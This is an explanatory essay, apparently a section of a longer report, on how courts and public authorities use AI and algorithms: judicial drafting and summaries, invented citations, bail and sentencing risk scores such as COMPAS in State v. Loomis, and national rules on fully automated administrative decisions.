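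Sorting cases can come close to deciding them. Brazil's Supreme Court uses a system called VICTOR to help assess whether it should admit an appeal. Satterthwaite reports that a person takes 44 minutes on average to do work that VICTOR does in seconds. If the court rejects an appeal at this stage, the case is over, so an error here can matter as much as an error in a judgment.

AI summaries influence decisions in less visible ways. A judge who reads one that leaves out a witness's change of story won't know that anything is missing. English judges therefore still have to read the underlying documents, which takes up much of the time the summary saved.

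A different problem in legal research is that AI tools can invent cases. Satterthwaite cites a study in which specialist research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made things up between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers tested the tools in 2024, and newer ones may be more accurate. A judge can easily catch an invented case by looking it up, so the English advice against using AI for research is probably too cautious for a judge who checks every citation.

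### What Phillips v. Parlade decided

Volokh reads the US Constitution as requiring human judges in federal courts, but no federal statute clearly settles what happens if a judge lets AI do her work. A 2026 Nevada case seems at first to permit letting AI do a judge's work.

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued the state judge Mari Parlade over her rulings on motions in his family court case. *No Can Sue*, by Yona, explains that he sued her personally. Phillips claimed she had relied "wholly" on AI, "without any discretionary human thought". On 12 August 2026 the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit with prejudice, so he can't bring it again.

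American judges are immune from civil suits even if they acted maliciously or went beyond their authority. They lose this immunity if the act wasn't judicial or if they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied because a machine had done all the judging.

Navarro used the standard test for a judicial act, which Reason quotes. A court asks whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before that judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in her official role. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and Phillips's case was before Parlade. Phillips hadn't claimed that anything happened outside her chambers, and he cited no authority for the argument about jurisdiction. The test concerns the kind of act rather than the thinking behind it, so it left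 little room for the question Phillips wanted to raise.

The court therefore decided that Phillips couldn't sue Parlade in federal court over his allegations, even if they were true. It didn't find that she had used AI, and Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, points out that no fact in the decision supports the claim that she did. The court also didn't decide whether a ruling written entirely by AI would be valid, whether it would deny a litigant due process, or whether a judge could lose her job over it. Volokh notes that litigants can still raise such objections in a state appeal or a disciplinary complaint. Other courts don't have to follow a district court's ruling.

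It was also a poor case for testing the question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) counts at least ten federal suits by Phillips about alleged misconduct connected with state courts, and notes that he had won none. A magistrate judge had recommended dismissing this one a year earlier.

The ruling still shows how little protection a litigant has. If she suspects that a judge let AI decide her case, she can appeal, but the appeal court will normally see only the written ruling. She has no obvious way to find out how the judge produced it.

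### What judges do with AI

Many people who work in courts already use AI. In a 2023 UNESCO survey, 44% of "judicial operators", a group that includes prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges, had used it for work, and only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines. UNESCO received 563 responses from 96 countries, but the respondents weren't a random sample, so the share of all judges who use AI may be very different from 44%.

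A Northwestern University survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges received 112 replies. About 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but about 22% used one daily or weekly. Judges who are interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the figures for all federal judges could be lower.

Some judges have been open about using chatbots. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" also covered an in-ground trampoline. He asked ChatGPT and another chatbot what the word ordinarily means and whether installing the trampoline counted. Both answered that it did. The court decided the case on other grounds, so the answers did not affect the outcome. In a separate opinion, Newsom described the experiment and suggested that language models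 could help judges find the ordinary meaning of words, alongside dictionaries, because the models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing.

In a later case that year, Newsom asked three models what "physically restrained" means, ten times each. The answers varied a little but had a common core, and he thought people's answers would vary in roughly the same way. This is a limited use of AI, and Newsom published his questions so that others could criticise them. But the wording of a question can affect the answer, and a judge who tried several versions could choose the one that gave the answer she liked.

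Other judges found out only afterwards that their staff had used AI. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, such as quotations that didn't exist. They later told the Senate that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, a search tool based on language models. Both drafts went out before the usual checks. Each ruling carried a judge's name, so both would have satisfied a rule that a human judge must sign.

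India has had more serious cases. A trial court in Andhra Pradesh relied on four Supreme Court judgments that didn't exist. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* reports that the Supreme Court called this "misconduct" rather than an error in deciding. In September 2026, the Supreme Court cancelled a customs penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on a diamond trader, according to a Hindi-language report from ETV Bharat. The customs authority had relied on precedents that were false or misdescribed and seemed to come from AI. The Gujarat High Court had rejected the trader's challenge that January, so one round of human review had left the penalty in place.

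Chandrachud thinks invented cases are the easier problem, because anyone can look up a citation in 30 seconds. He worries more about an invented paragraph attributed to a real judgment, which "will pass every casual check". A tribunal had already issued orders containing such passages.

### When AI drafts the judgment

Law clerks already draft many of the opinions that American judges sign, and few people think the clerks decide those cases. By this reasoning, a judge who edits and signs an AI draft is doing nothing new.

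Unlike a language model, a clerk can object to the judge's reasoning. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that their reasons for the planned result didn't hold up once written out, and some have changed their minds because of it. A language model will write a fluent opinion for either side, so a judge who uses one may never get that warning. She could ask for a draft for each side and compare them, but that takes longer, and judges usually use the tool to save time.

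Satterthwaite doubts that a judge's check can make up for this. She argues that tools that assist judges are extremely difficult to separate from tools that interfere with their decisions. For example, software that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning. A judge who repeated all the tool's work to verify it would also save no time. Her view is too pessimistic about some tasks, since checking a quotation takes much less time than finding one. It is more convincing about omissions, because a judge must know the file to notice that something is missing.

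It also matters whether the judge decides before consulting an AI. In the Colombian case the judge had made his decision before he asked ChatGPT, and the Constitutional Court relied on that. If he had asked first and then agreed, the judgment might have contained the same text, but it would be much harder to say who had decided. A judge can use an AI draft and still decide the case herself if she knows the evidence, has settled on the result and the main reasons, and could defend both without the tool. A judge who reads a persuasive draft before forming a view has given up some of the decision, even if she corrects a few sentences.

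In 2025, the English tax judge Christopher McNall set a good example of openness when he decided an application without a hearing. He stated in his decision that he had used AI to summarise documents, had checked the summaries, and had reached the decision himself. He didn't have to disclose this, because English guidance doesn't generally require judges to describe their preparatory work. Brazil's resolution leaves it to the judge whether to mention that AI helped write a decision. Litigants in both countries therefore usually can't tell whether the judge started from the case file or from an AI draft.

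## May a risk score shape bail and sentencing?

A judge can check the reasons in an AI draft against the file, but a risk score gives her a number, which is harder to argue with. The score estimates how likely a person is to miss court or commit another crime, and the judge still makes the decision. American courts use these scores at bail hearings, held soon after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to release a defendant awaiting trial and on what conditions. They also use them at sentencing, when a judge decides what happens to someone already convicted.

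### How a score is built

The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American bail tool, works much like a points table. Its nine factors cover the defendant's age and details of past and current charges. Its designers seem to have estimated statistically how strongly each factor is associated with later trouble, then rounded the results to whole numbers so that staff could add them up. The totals give a six-level score for missing court, another for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Race and sex aren't inputs.

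A second formula combines these scores with the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct, and recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond" (release without a deposit). Local officials choose how much risk to accept, so the same defendant could get different recommendations in two counties.

Most risk tools in use are of this simple kind. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one court or parole system that used advanced machine learning, the Pennsylvania parole board. COMPAS, the best-known commercial tool, also seems to be a fairly simple formula, but its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the details as a trade secret.

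### What "high risk" means

Suppose a county releases 1,000 defendants and 250 of them commit a new crime before trial, about the rate in a Wisconsin trial discussed below. A tool labels 300 of the 1,000 "high risk", and 135 of those 300 commit a new crime. "High risk" then means a 45% chance of a new crime, so most people with that label don't commit one. The tool also fails to label 115 people who do.

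Violent crime is much rarer. If 50 of the 1,000 defendants commit a violent crime, including 15 of the 100 people the tool flags, a flagged person is three times as likely as the average defendant to commit one. But the other 85 flagged people would have harmed nobody. These numbers, apart from the overall rates, are invented but realistic for tools of this quality.

A COMPAS score ranks a person from one to ten against a comparison group, so an 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

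Researchers usually measure a tool by how often it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who doesn't. Guessing at random would score 50%, and a perfect tool would score 100%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report between 64% and 73% for six pretrial tools. These tools do better than chance, but they rank the wrong person higher in roughly three of every ten such pairs.

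### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. It also warned that the scores weren't meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in sentencing. In ruling out probation, the judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis received eleven years, six of them in confinement.

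Eric Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing denied him due process in three ways. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis said he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula. The court replied that he could check the answers fed into it, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and dispute the resulting score. He also said that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score were decisive, but allowed it as one factor among several. Finally, he objected that COMPAS took sex into account. The court held that this made the tool more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex.

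A Wisconsin judge may therefore consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may it be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

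- the developer has kept secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- Northpointe developed it for prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

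One objection is that nobody can tell whether a score was decisive. At a later hearing, the trial judge said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. But a judge has a reason to say this about his own sentence, and he could believe it and be wrong. Requiring independent factors to support the sentence doesn't help much, because COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history. A judge who cites a long record and then a high score may be counting the same facts twice.

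The limits are also hard to reconcile with each other. The court allows judges to use low scores to divert people who would otherwise go to prison. A high score can then keep someone else from being diverted, so the score does affect who goes to prison. The law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal.

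Two justices agreed with the result but had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The two words differ clearly in meaning, but the distinction is very hard to enforce in court. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that the court didn't understand COMPAS and had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

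### Banning scores instead

If risk scores are banned, courts don't have to work out how much a score influenced a decision. The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations would ban scores that predict whether a person will offend, reoffend or miss court, and they specifically mention bail. They would also forbid using AI to score the credibility of witnesses or predict how an accused person will behave. The ban would apply however accurate the tools became, so it doesn't rest on their current performance.

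The ban may not cover the Public Safety Assessment. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers, learns, and generates" outputs. The assessment is a fixed set of points that a clerk could add up by hand, so a court might find that it isn't AI.

The draft also wouldn't clearly prevent a judge from consulting a chatbot about bail. *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026) describes how, in a murder case in March 2023, a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court stopped a bail hearing to ask ChatGPT about bail law in cases of cruel assault. He denied bail and said in his order that he had consulted the chatbot. A general question about law isn't a prediction about the defendant, so under the draft it would probably count as legal research, which courts may approve. But the answer could still have influenced the bail decision.

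The EU's AI Act more narrowly bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A tool like COMPAS, which relies mainly on criminal records and leaves the decision to a judge, would probably be classed as high-risk rather than banned.

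### Do judges follow the score?

The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, the court showed judges the Public Safety Assessment in some bail cases, chosen at random, and hid it in the others (*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025)). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the total, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The same judge decided cases with and without the score. The last three rows below follow from the paper's published counts.

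| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

The right-hand column shows the judge agreeing with the tool about three times out of four, but the judge agreed with it 70% of the time without seeing it, so the agreement is not good evidence of deference. The score changed the decision in about one case in 18, and hardly changed how many people had to pay cash bail. When the judge departed from the recommendation, the decision was usually more lenient, and the judge did not follow nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

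This bears directly on *Loomis*, because a score that changes one decision in 18 is decisive for some defendants. Nobody could tell from a single ruling whether the score had decided it. The researchers could detect the effect in the trial only by comparing hundreds of cases.

Showing the judge the score didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. It didn't significantly change how often the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well, or released someone who did not behave well. Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the journal version, published in 2025. These are interim results from one county, so other judges might respond differently.

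Virginia's judges seem to have made similar use of scores. In 2003 the state introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders who could safely avoid prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence shrank over time. Judges treated some groups, including young offenders, more leniently than the tool recommended, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but many judges think it makes an offender less blameworthy, and a sentence has to reflect blame as well as risk.

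A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. In later work on Kentucky, she found that a lenient recommendation itself made judges more lenient in borderline cases. She suggests the reason is that judges get less blame for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime if a tool recommended the release. If so, a judge may follow a recommendation without believing it.

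Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects and that judges show little sign of automation bias. That is a fair conclusion about the bail and sentencing tools used so far. It is less reassuring about tools that judges find more convincing, since a judge who ignores a crude points table might trust a fluent written assessment.

### Do their overrides help?

A judge who overrides a score may know something the tool doesn't, such as that the defendant's brother has promised to drive him to court, or she may be reacting to something irrelevant, such as his tattoos. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

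Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors found a way around this problem with data from New York City, where courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' releases show how many of those defendants get into trouble. Kleinberg's team simulated a machine-learning model choosing whom to jail. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could have cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

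Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. Strict judges jailed more people at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the most dangerous defendants.

These gains come from a simulation, and the model was more sophisticated than the tools courts use. In Dane County, following the Public Safety Assessment in every case would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. Whether the tool is worse overall depends on how one weighs wrongly demanding cash against wrongly releasing someone. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge alone is clearly preferable if the first error is at least 1.63 times as bad as the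 second. They found no weighting under which the tool alone was clearly better.

They also tested a language model, Llama 3, by giving it the same inputs and asking whether to impose cash bail. It was harsher than the judge and made more errors. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and had no access to the file or the defendant, so the test is weak evidence about newer models. But it suggests that asking a chatbot at a bail hearing could push a judge towards detention.

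*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, compares judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe what seems to separate the two groups. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose case files showed aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. So judges can use their discretion to add information that a score lacks, but most in this study didn't. A court that lets every judge override freely gets many bad overrides along with the good ones. It could reduce the bad ones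 by telling judges how the people they released against advice behaved, so that they could learn which of their instincts to trust.

### Fairness between groups

In 2016 ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that the tool was far more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high risk, and more likely to wrongly label white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, as an invented example shows:

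| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 400 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk | 600 | 200 |
| Rearrested among those labelled high risk | 360 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Labelled high risk among those not rearrested | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

"High risk" means a 60% chance of rearrest in both groups, yet among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to get the label. The tool could equalise both figures by labelling fewer people in group A. If it labelled 150 people there and 90 of them were later rearrested, the label would still mean a 60% chance of rearrest, and 10% of those not rearrested would get it, as in group B. But the tool would then miss 310 of the 400 people rearrested in group A (78%), against 80 of 200 in group B (40%). When groups have different rearrest rates, no realistic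 tool can equalise the rearrest rate among people labelled high risk, the rate of false alarms and the rate of misses at once. A legislature that wants a fair tool therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

The rearrest rates may be unfair, since police catch more crime where they patrol more. In India, Muslims are 14.2% of the population and 18.7% of prisoners awaiting trial, according to Pandit and Zaffar. A tool trained on such records could treat past discrimination as evidence of risk. Missed court dates are safer to predict, because they depend much less on where police patrol.

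Defenders of scores reply that judges without them aren't neutral either. Kleinberg's model could have reduced jailing and racial disparities at the same time. In Virginia, Black offenders received longer sentences than the tool's recommendations and their other recorded characteristics would predict, and in Kentucky the overrides favoured white defendants. The reply shows that leaving the final decision to a judge can add unfairness as well as correct it, though it doesn't justify using a biased tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis from Dane County, found that the score had no substantial effect on racial differences, but found some signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

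Bias is much easier to measure in a risk-scoring tool than in a single judge. ProPublica tested Northpointe's tool by comparing its scores with later arrest records, without needing the formula. Most judges decide too few similar cases for the same kind of test to distinguish a pattern from chance.

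## When may a public authority decide without a human?

Most state decisions about people never reach a judge. Officials assess taxes, register cars, grant benefits and issue penalties, often by the million, and many legal systems let software do some of this alone. Usually, the software may apply a fixed rule but may not exercise discretion. For example, it may determine that a form arrived nine days late and charge the fee set by law, but it may not decide whether to waive the fee.

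An invented law helps to test this line. Restaurants must report their food waste to a regional authority by 31 March, and those that file late owe a €200 penalty. The authority may waive the penalty if paying it would cause undue hardship. Anna files three weeks late because she spent March in hospital, and her restaurant has lost most of its customers.

### Germany's three conditions

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has applied since 1 January 2017. It came in through an act to modernise taxation, as Ludwigs and Velling, in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, explain. It covers "administrative acts", binding rulings by an authority such as a permit or a penalty notice. Software may issue one without any human involvement if:

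1. a legal provision permits it;
2. the authority has no discretion;
3. the authority has no margin of assessment.

German lawyers distinguish the second and third conditions by which part of a rule leaves the authority some freedom. A typical rule has a condition and a consequence. For example, if a report is late, the authority charges €200. Discretion concerns the consequence, and the word "may" usually signals it. A margin of assessment concerns whether the condition is met. It exists where the law uses an open term and the courts largely accept the authority's view of whether the facts fit, as they do when examiners judge an essay. Most open terms don't give the authority such a margin. If it closes a business because the owner is "unreliable", for example, a court decides for itself whether she was.

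Anna's authority would first need a legal provision that allows fully automated decisions. The treaty on broadcasting fees could serve as a model. Its provision, reproduced in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets regional broadcasters issue fee notices fully automatically when the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Without a similar clause in the food waste law, an official would have to decide every penalty, however simple.

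The second condition depends on how the legislature drafted the waiver. German courts treat an authority's failure to use its discretion as a legal error. If the waiver is part of the penalty decision, the authority must consider it for every late restaurant, so software can't issue any of the notices alone. If the waiver is a separate decision made on application, software can send the €200 notices and an official can deal with Anna's request.

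If the legislature replaced "may waive" with "must waive", the authority would no longer have any discretion. It would probably have no margin of assessment either, because a court would decide for itself what "undue hardship" means. Section 35a would then let a machine rule on Anna's hardship, which is the hardest part of the case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, point out the same gap with the phrase "prevailing public interest", which courts can fully review but which they think algorithms cannot handle. Some scholars would read section 35a as excluding such terms, but its legislative history doesn't support that reading.

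Another provision, added in 2017, partly fills the gap. An authority that uses automated systems must consider relevant facts that a person submits, even if the automated procedure would have missed them. If Anna writes that she was in hospital, the authority can't ignore her letter just because the software has no field for it.

Breaking section 35a has fairly weak consequences. A machine-made notice that no law authorised is unlawful but usually not void, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that courts may disregard the breach as an error of form. A restaurant that filed late might therefore still have to pay. If a machine refused Anna's waiver, the breach would be more serious and the refusal could be void, because the authority would also have failed to use its discretion.

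German authorities have barely used their power to fully automate decisions. The few examples include broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. Legal scholars often add traffic lights, since a red light is technically an order from a public authority that no official issues in person.

### Looser rules for tax and benefits

Germany's separate procedural codes for tax and social benefits take a different approach. They allow authorities to fully automate tax assessments and benefit decisions "provided there is no reason for the individual case to be processed by officials", in the Tax Code's version. Neither rule mentions discretion. Guckelberger (2024) writes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that the authorities decide for themselves whether to automate fully.

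A tax return reaches an official in three situations: risk-management software flags it, an official picks it in a random check, or the taxpayer asks for a person by writing in a special section of the return. The tax authorities keep the software's criteria confidential.

Section 35a sorts decisions by type in advance, whereas the tax rule sorts individual cases as they arrive. The tax rule is more sensible for a system that handles millions of returns, because even the most routine category can contain an unusual return. Its weakness is that software largely determines which cases a human sees, so an error the software can't detect reaches an official only if the taxpayer notices it or a random check catches it.

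Most German states have copied section 35a, but Bavaria's 2022 digital act dropped the section's restrictions on fully automated procedures. Authorities there must regularly check their algorithms for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and must offer advice and hearings by non-digital means. Bavaria therefore protects people mainly by ensuring they can reach an official.

### How other countries draw the line

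In Finland, a public authority may automate a decision if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. People must write the decision rules in advance, which excludes systems that learn their own criteria from data. Anyone who receives an automated decision must generally be able to have an official review it free of charge. Finland passed this law, in force since May 2023, after a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax authority's automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis.

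Sweden is much more permissive. Its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows one official, several officials together or an automated process to make a decision. The Act doesn't exclude discretionary decisions from automation, but authorities must still be objective and follow the EU's data protection rules, among other duties.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld, with conditions, a law that let authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, which members of parliament had challenged. The authority must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and be able to explain to them in detail how it worked. If someone appeals to the authority, it can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. No authority may base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without human control and validation. The Council saw no need for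 a general ban on automating individual assessments, as long as the authority defines the criteria beforehand.

Italy's Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), the highest administrative court, went further in a dispute about teachers. An algorithm had assigned teachers to provinces far from home even though their preferred provinces had vacancies, and nobody had told them how it worked. A regional court had rejected the whole approach. In April 2019, in a related case, the Council of State accepted automation for standardised procedures without discretion. *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) then found no reason, in principle or in practice, to limit algorithms to rule-bound acts.

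That passage wasn't necessary to decide the case, because the teachers' transfers followed objective criteria. The Council also set two minimum conditions for any public decision made with an algorithm. The people affected must be able to find out how the algorithm works, even if the software company wants to keep it secret. The responsible authority must also be able to check whether the result is logical and lawful. The ministry lost its appeal. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, call the resulting principle "non-exclusivity", meaning that an official must be able to confirm or reject what the algorithm produced.

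Parliament has since limited when public authorities may decide without a human. Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025 according to Chambers, allows them to use AI only to support their work, and a person remains solely responsible for the decision. The law uses the EU's definition of AI, which might not cover simple rule-based software.

Spain leaves part of the question to its regions. Aragon bans automated acts that require subjective criteria, according to Ferrari Zumbini's *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (2026). Austria's rules concern who approves a decision rather than how much choice it involves. Written decisions generally need an authorised person's signature, so the Constitutional Court permits automated ones only if a specific law attributes them to an authority and removes the need for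 a signature. A ministerial draft, explained in the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, would allow fully automated decisions under the general procedure act.

These rules produce different answers in Anna's case. The table assumes that her waiver is a separate decision.

| Legal system | Can software alone charge the €200? | Can software alone refuse Anna's waiver? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Yes, if a law permits it | No, as long as the law uses "may" |
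| Germany, Tax Code (if this were a tax return) | Yes, unless something calls for an official | Probably not, since her explanation is a reason for an official to look |
| Finland | Yes, under rules written in advance | Only after an official has assessed the hardship |
| Sweden | Yes | The procedure act doesn't forbid it |
| France | Yes, if the authority discloses and can explain the algorithm | Yes, under criteria fixed in advance, but not on appeal |
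| Italy | Yes, if people can learn how it works and an official can check it | No, if the software counts as AI; otherwise an official must be able to reject the result |
| Aragon | Yes | Probably not, since "undue" is a subjective criterion |

The countries agree about the penalty but not the waiver. Finland requires human involvement before the waiver decision takes effect, while France allows it to come afterwards, if Anna complains.

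### Does a decision need a mind?

An Australian case raises the more basic question of whether a machine's output is a decision at all. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office A$821,762.75 plus about A$344,000 in interest, which he had asked it to cancel. Accountants Daily reports that an officer then sent him a computer-generated letter accepting a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including the interest. He paid it, which would have saved him roughly A$327,000. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it cancelled only part of the interest.

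*‘It is a bad look’*, an article on the case, takes its title from a senior tax officer's comment on the refusal. The letter was unsigned but had the Deputy Commissioner's name printed at the bottom. The officer had used a template for bulk letters and couldn't change its text or interest calculation.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court of Australia judges held that the tax office had never decided to cancel the interest. They reasoned that a decision needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion, followed by an outward act that expresses it. Pintarich had received an automated letter, but nobody had gone through the mental process. The judge who first heard the case had reached the same result because neither the letter nor the circumstances showed that an officer had deliberated (AUSPUBLAW, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*,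 2018). The third appeal judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, arguing that machines were already making complex decisions and that the legal idea of a decision had to change with them. On 17 October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, 2018).

The majority's test protected the tax office in this case, though it may seem to protect people from machines. An authority that sends a generous letter by mistake can disown it because nobody had considered it, which the recipient has no way of knowing. The test could also harm someone who receives an unfavourable letter. Australia's main judicial review statute covers "decisions", so an automated penalty that doesn't count as one might be harder to challenge. *Deliberation and automation*, a journal article on the case, calls for a flexible, modern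 reading of the word.

The majority thought the circumstances were unusual, and legislation can avoid the problem. Australia's Migration Act, for example, treats the output of an approved computer program as the minister's own decision. This is better than making a decision depend on a mental process, because the minister is answerable whether or not a person considered the matter.

### Turning discretion into rules

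An authority that wants to automate Anna's waiver may not need new legislation. It can adopt an internal rule that defines hardship as, for example, at least 14 days in hospital or an income below €15,000. Software can apply that rule, and the authority has less discretion once it has bound itself to it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call such self-binding rules a borderline case of permissible automation.

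Legislatures can do the same openly. The 2016 act that introduced section 35a also rewrote Germany's surcharge for late tax returns, which had been discretionary. The surcharge is now generally mandatory if a return arrives more than 14 months after the end of the tax year. For each month of delay, it is 0.25% of the outstanding tax, with a minimum of €25. Software can apply this rule much more easily than the old one.

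In an older example, American disability benefits officials relied on vocational experts to judge whether a person could still find suitable work. In 1978 the government introduced tables that settled many cases by age, education, work experience and physical capacity, and the Supreme Court upheld them in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The tables, which involved no AI, were meant to make decisions more uniform.

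Replacing judgment with rules can therefore be an improvement, particularly if the authority publishes the rules and treats similar people alike. But it disadvantages people who narrowly miss the threshold. If Anna spent 12 days in hospital and her husband died in the same month, the penalty still applies under the rule, although an official would probably have waived it at once.

In the English case *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords held that an authority with discretion may adopt a policy, even a precise one, but must remain willing to listen to someone with something new to say. An authority that grants waivers by a threshold could therefore let software approve every applicant who meets it, but a person would have to read the letters from everyone else. That would remove most of the routine work and keep a human for the cases nobody thought of when the policy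 was written.

German courts also sometimes find that an authority's discretion has shrunk to zero because only one outcome would be lawful. If the €200 would plainly force Anna out of business, for example, the authority might have to waive it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think automated decisions may be lawful in such cases. But somebody usually has to study the case to discover that only one outcome is lawful, which leaves little to automate.

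### Can a machine weigh open factors?

The strongest practical reason for the line used to be that software couldn't exercise discretion. German authorities have mainly used deterministic programs, which follow fixed steps a court can trace. Such a program can compare two dates but can't decide whether Anna's letter describes undue hardship.

Language models can at least attempt this. One could read her letter, compare it with a thousand earlier waivers and write several paragraphs of reasons. Its judgments might not be good, but it is no longer plausible that only a person can weigh such factors. Ordinary programs are still better than language models at applying the fixed rules that the law already leaves to machines, because they are cheaper and don't misread dates.

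Language models also bring new risks. Two people in the same position may get different answers because one writes better, and applicants could share phrases that seem to work. The French conditions would be hard to meet too. A model that stays unchanged after release doesn't revise its own rules, but an authority would struggle to explain in detail how the model reached a particular result. These objections concern how well the models perform, and better models might overcome them.

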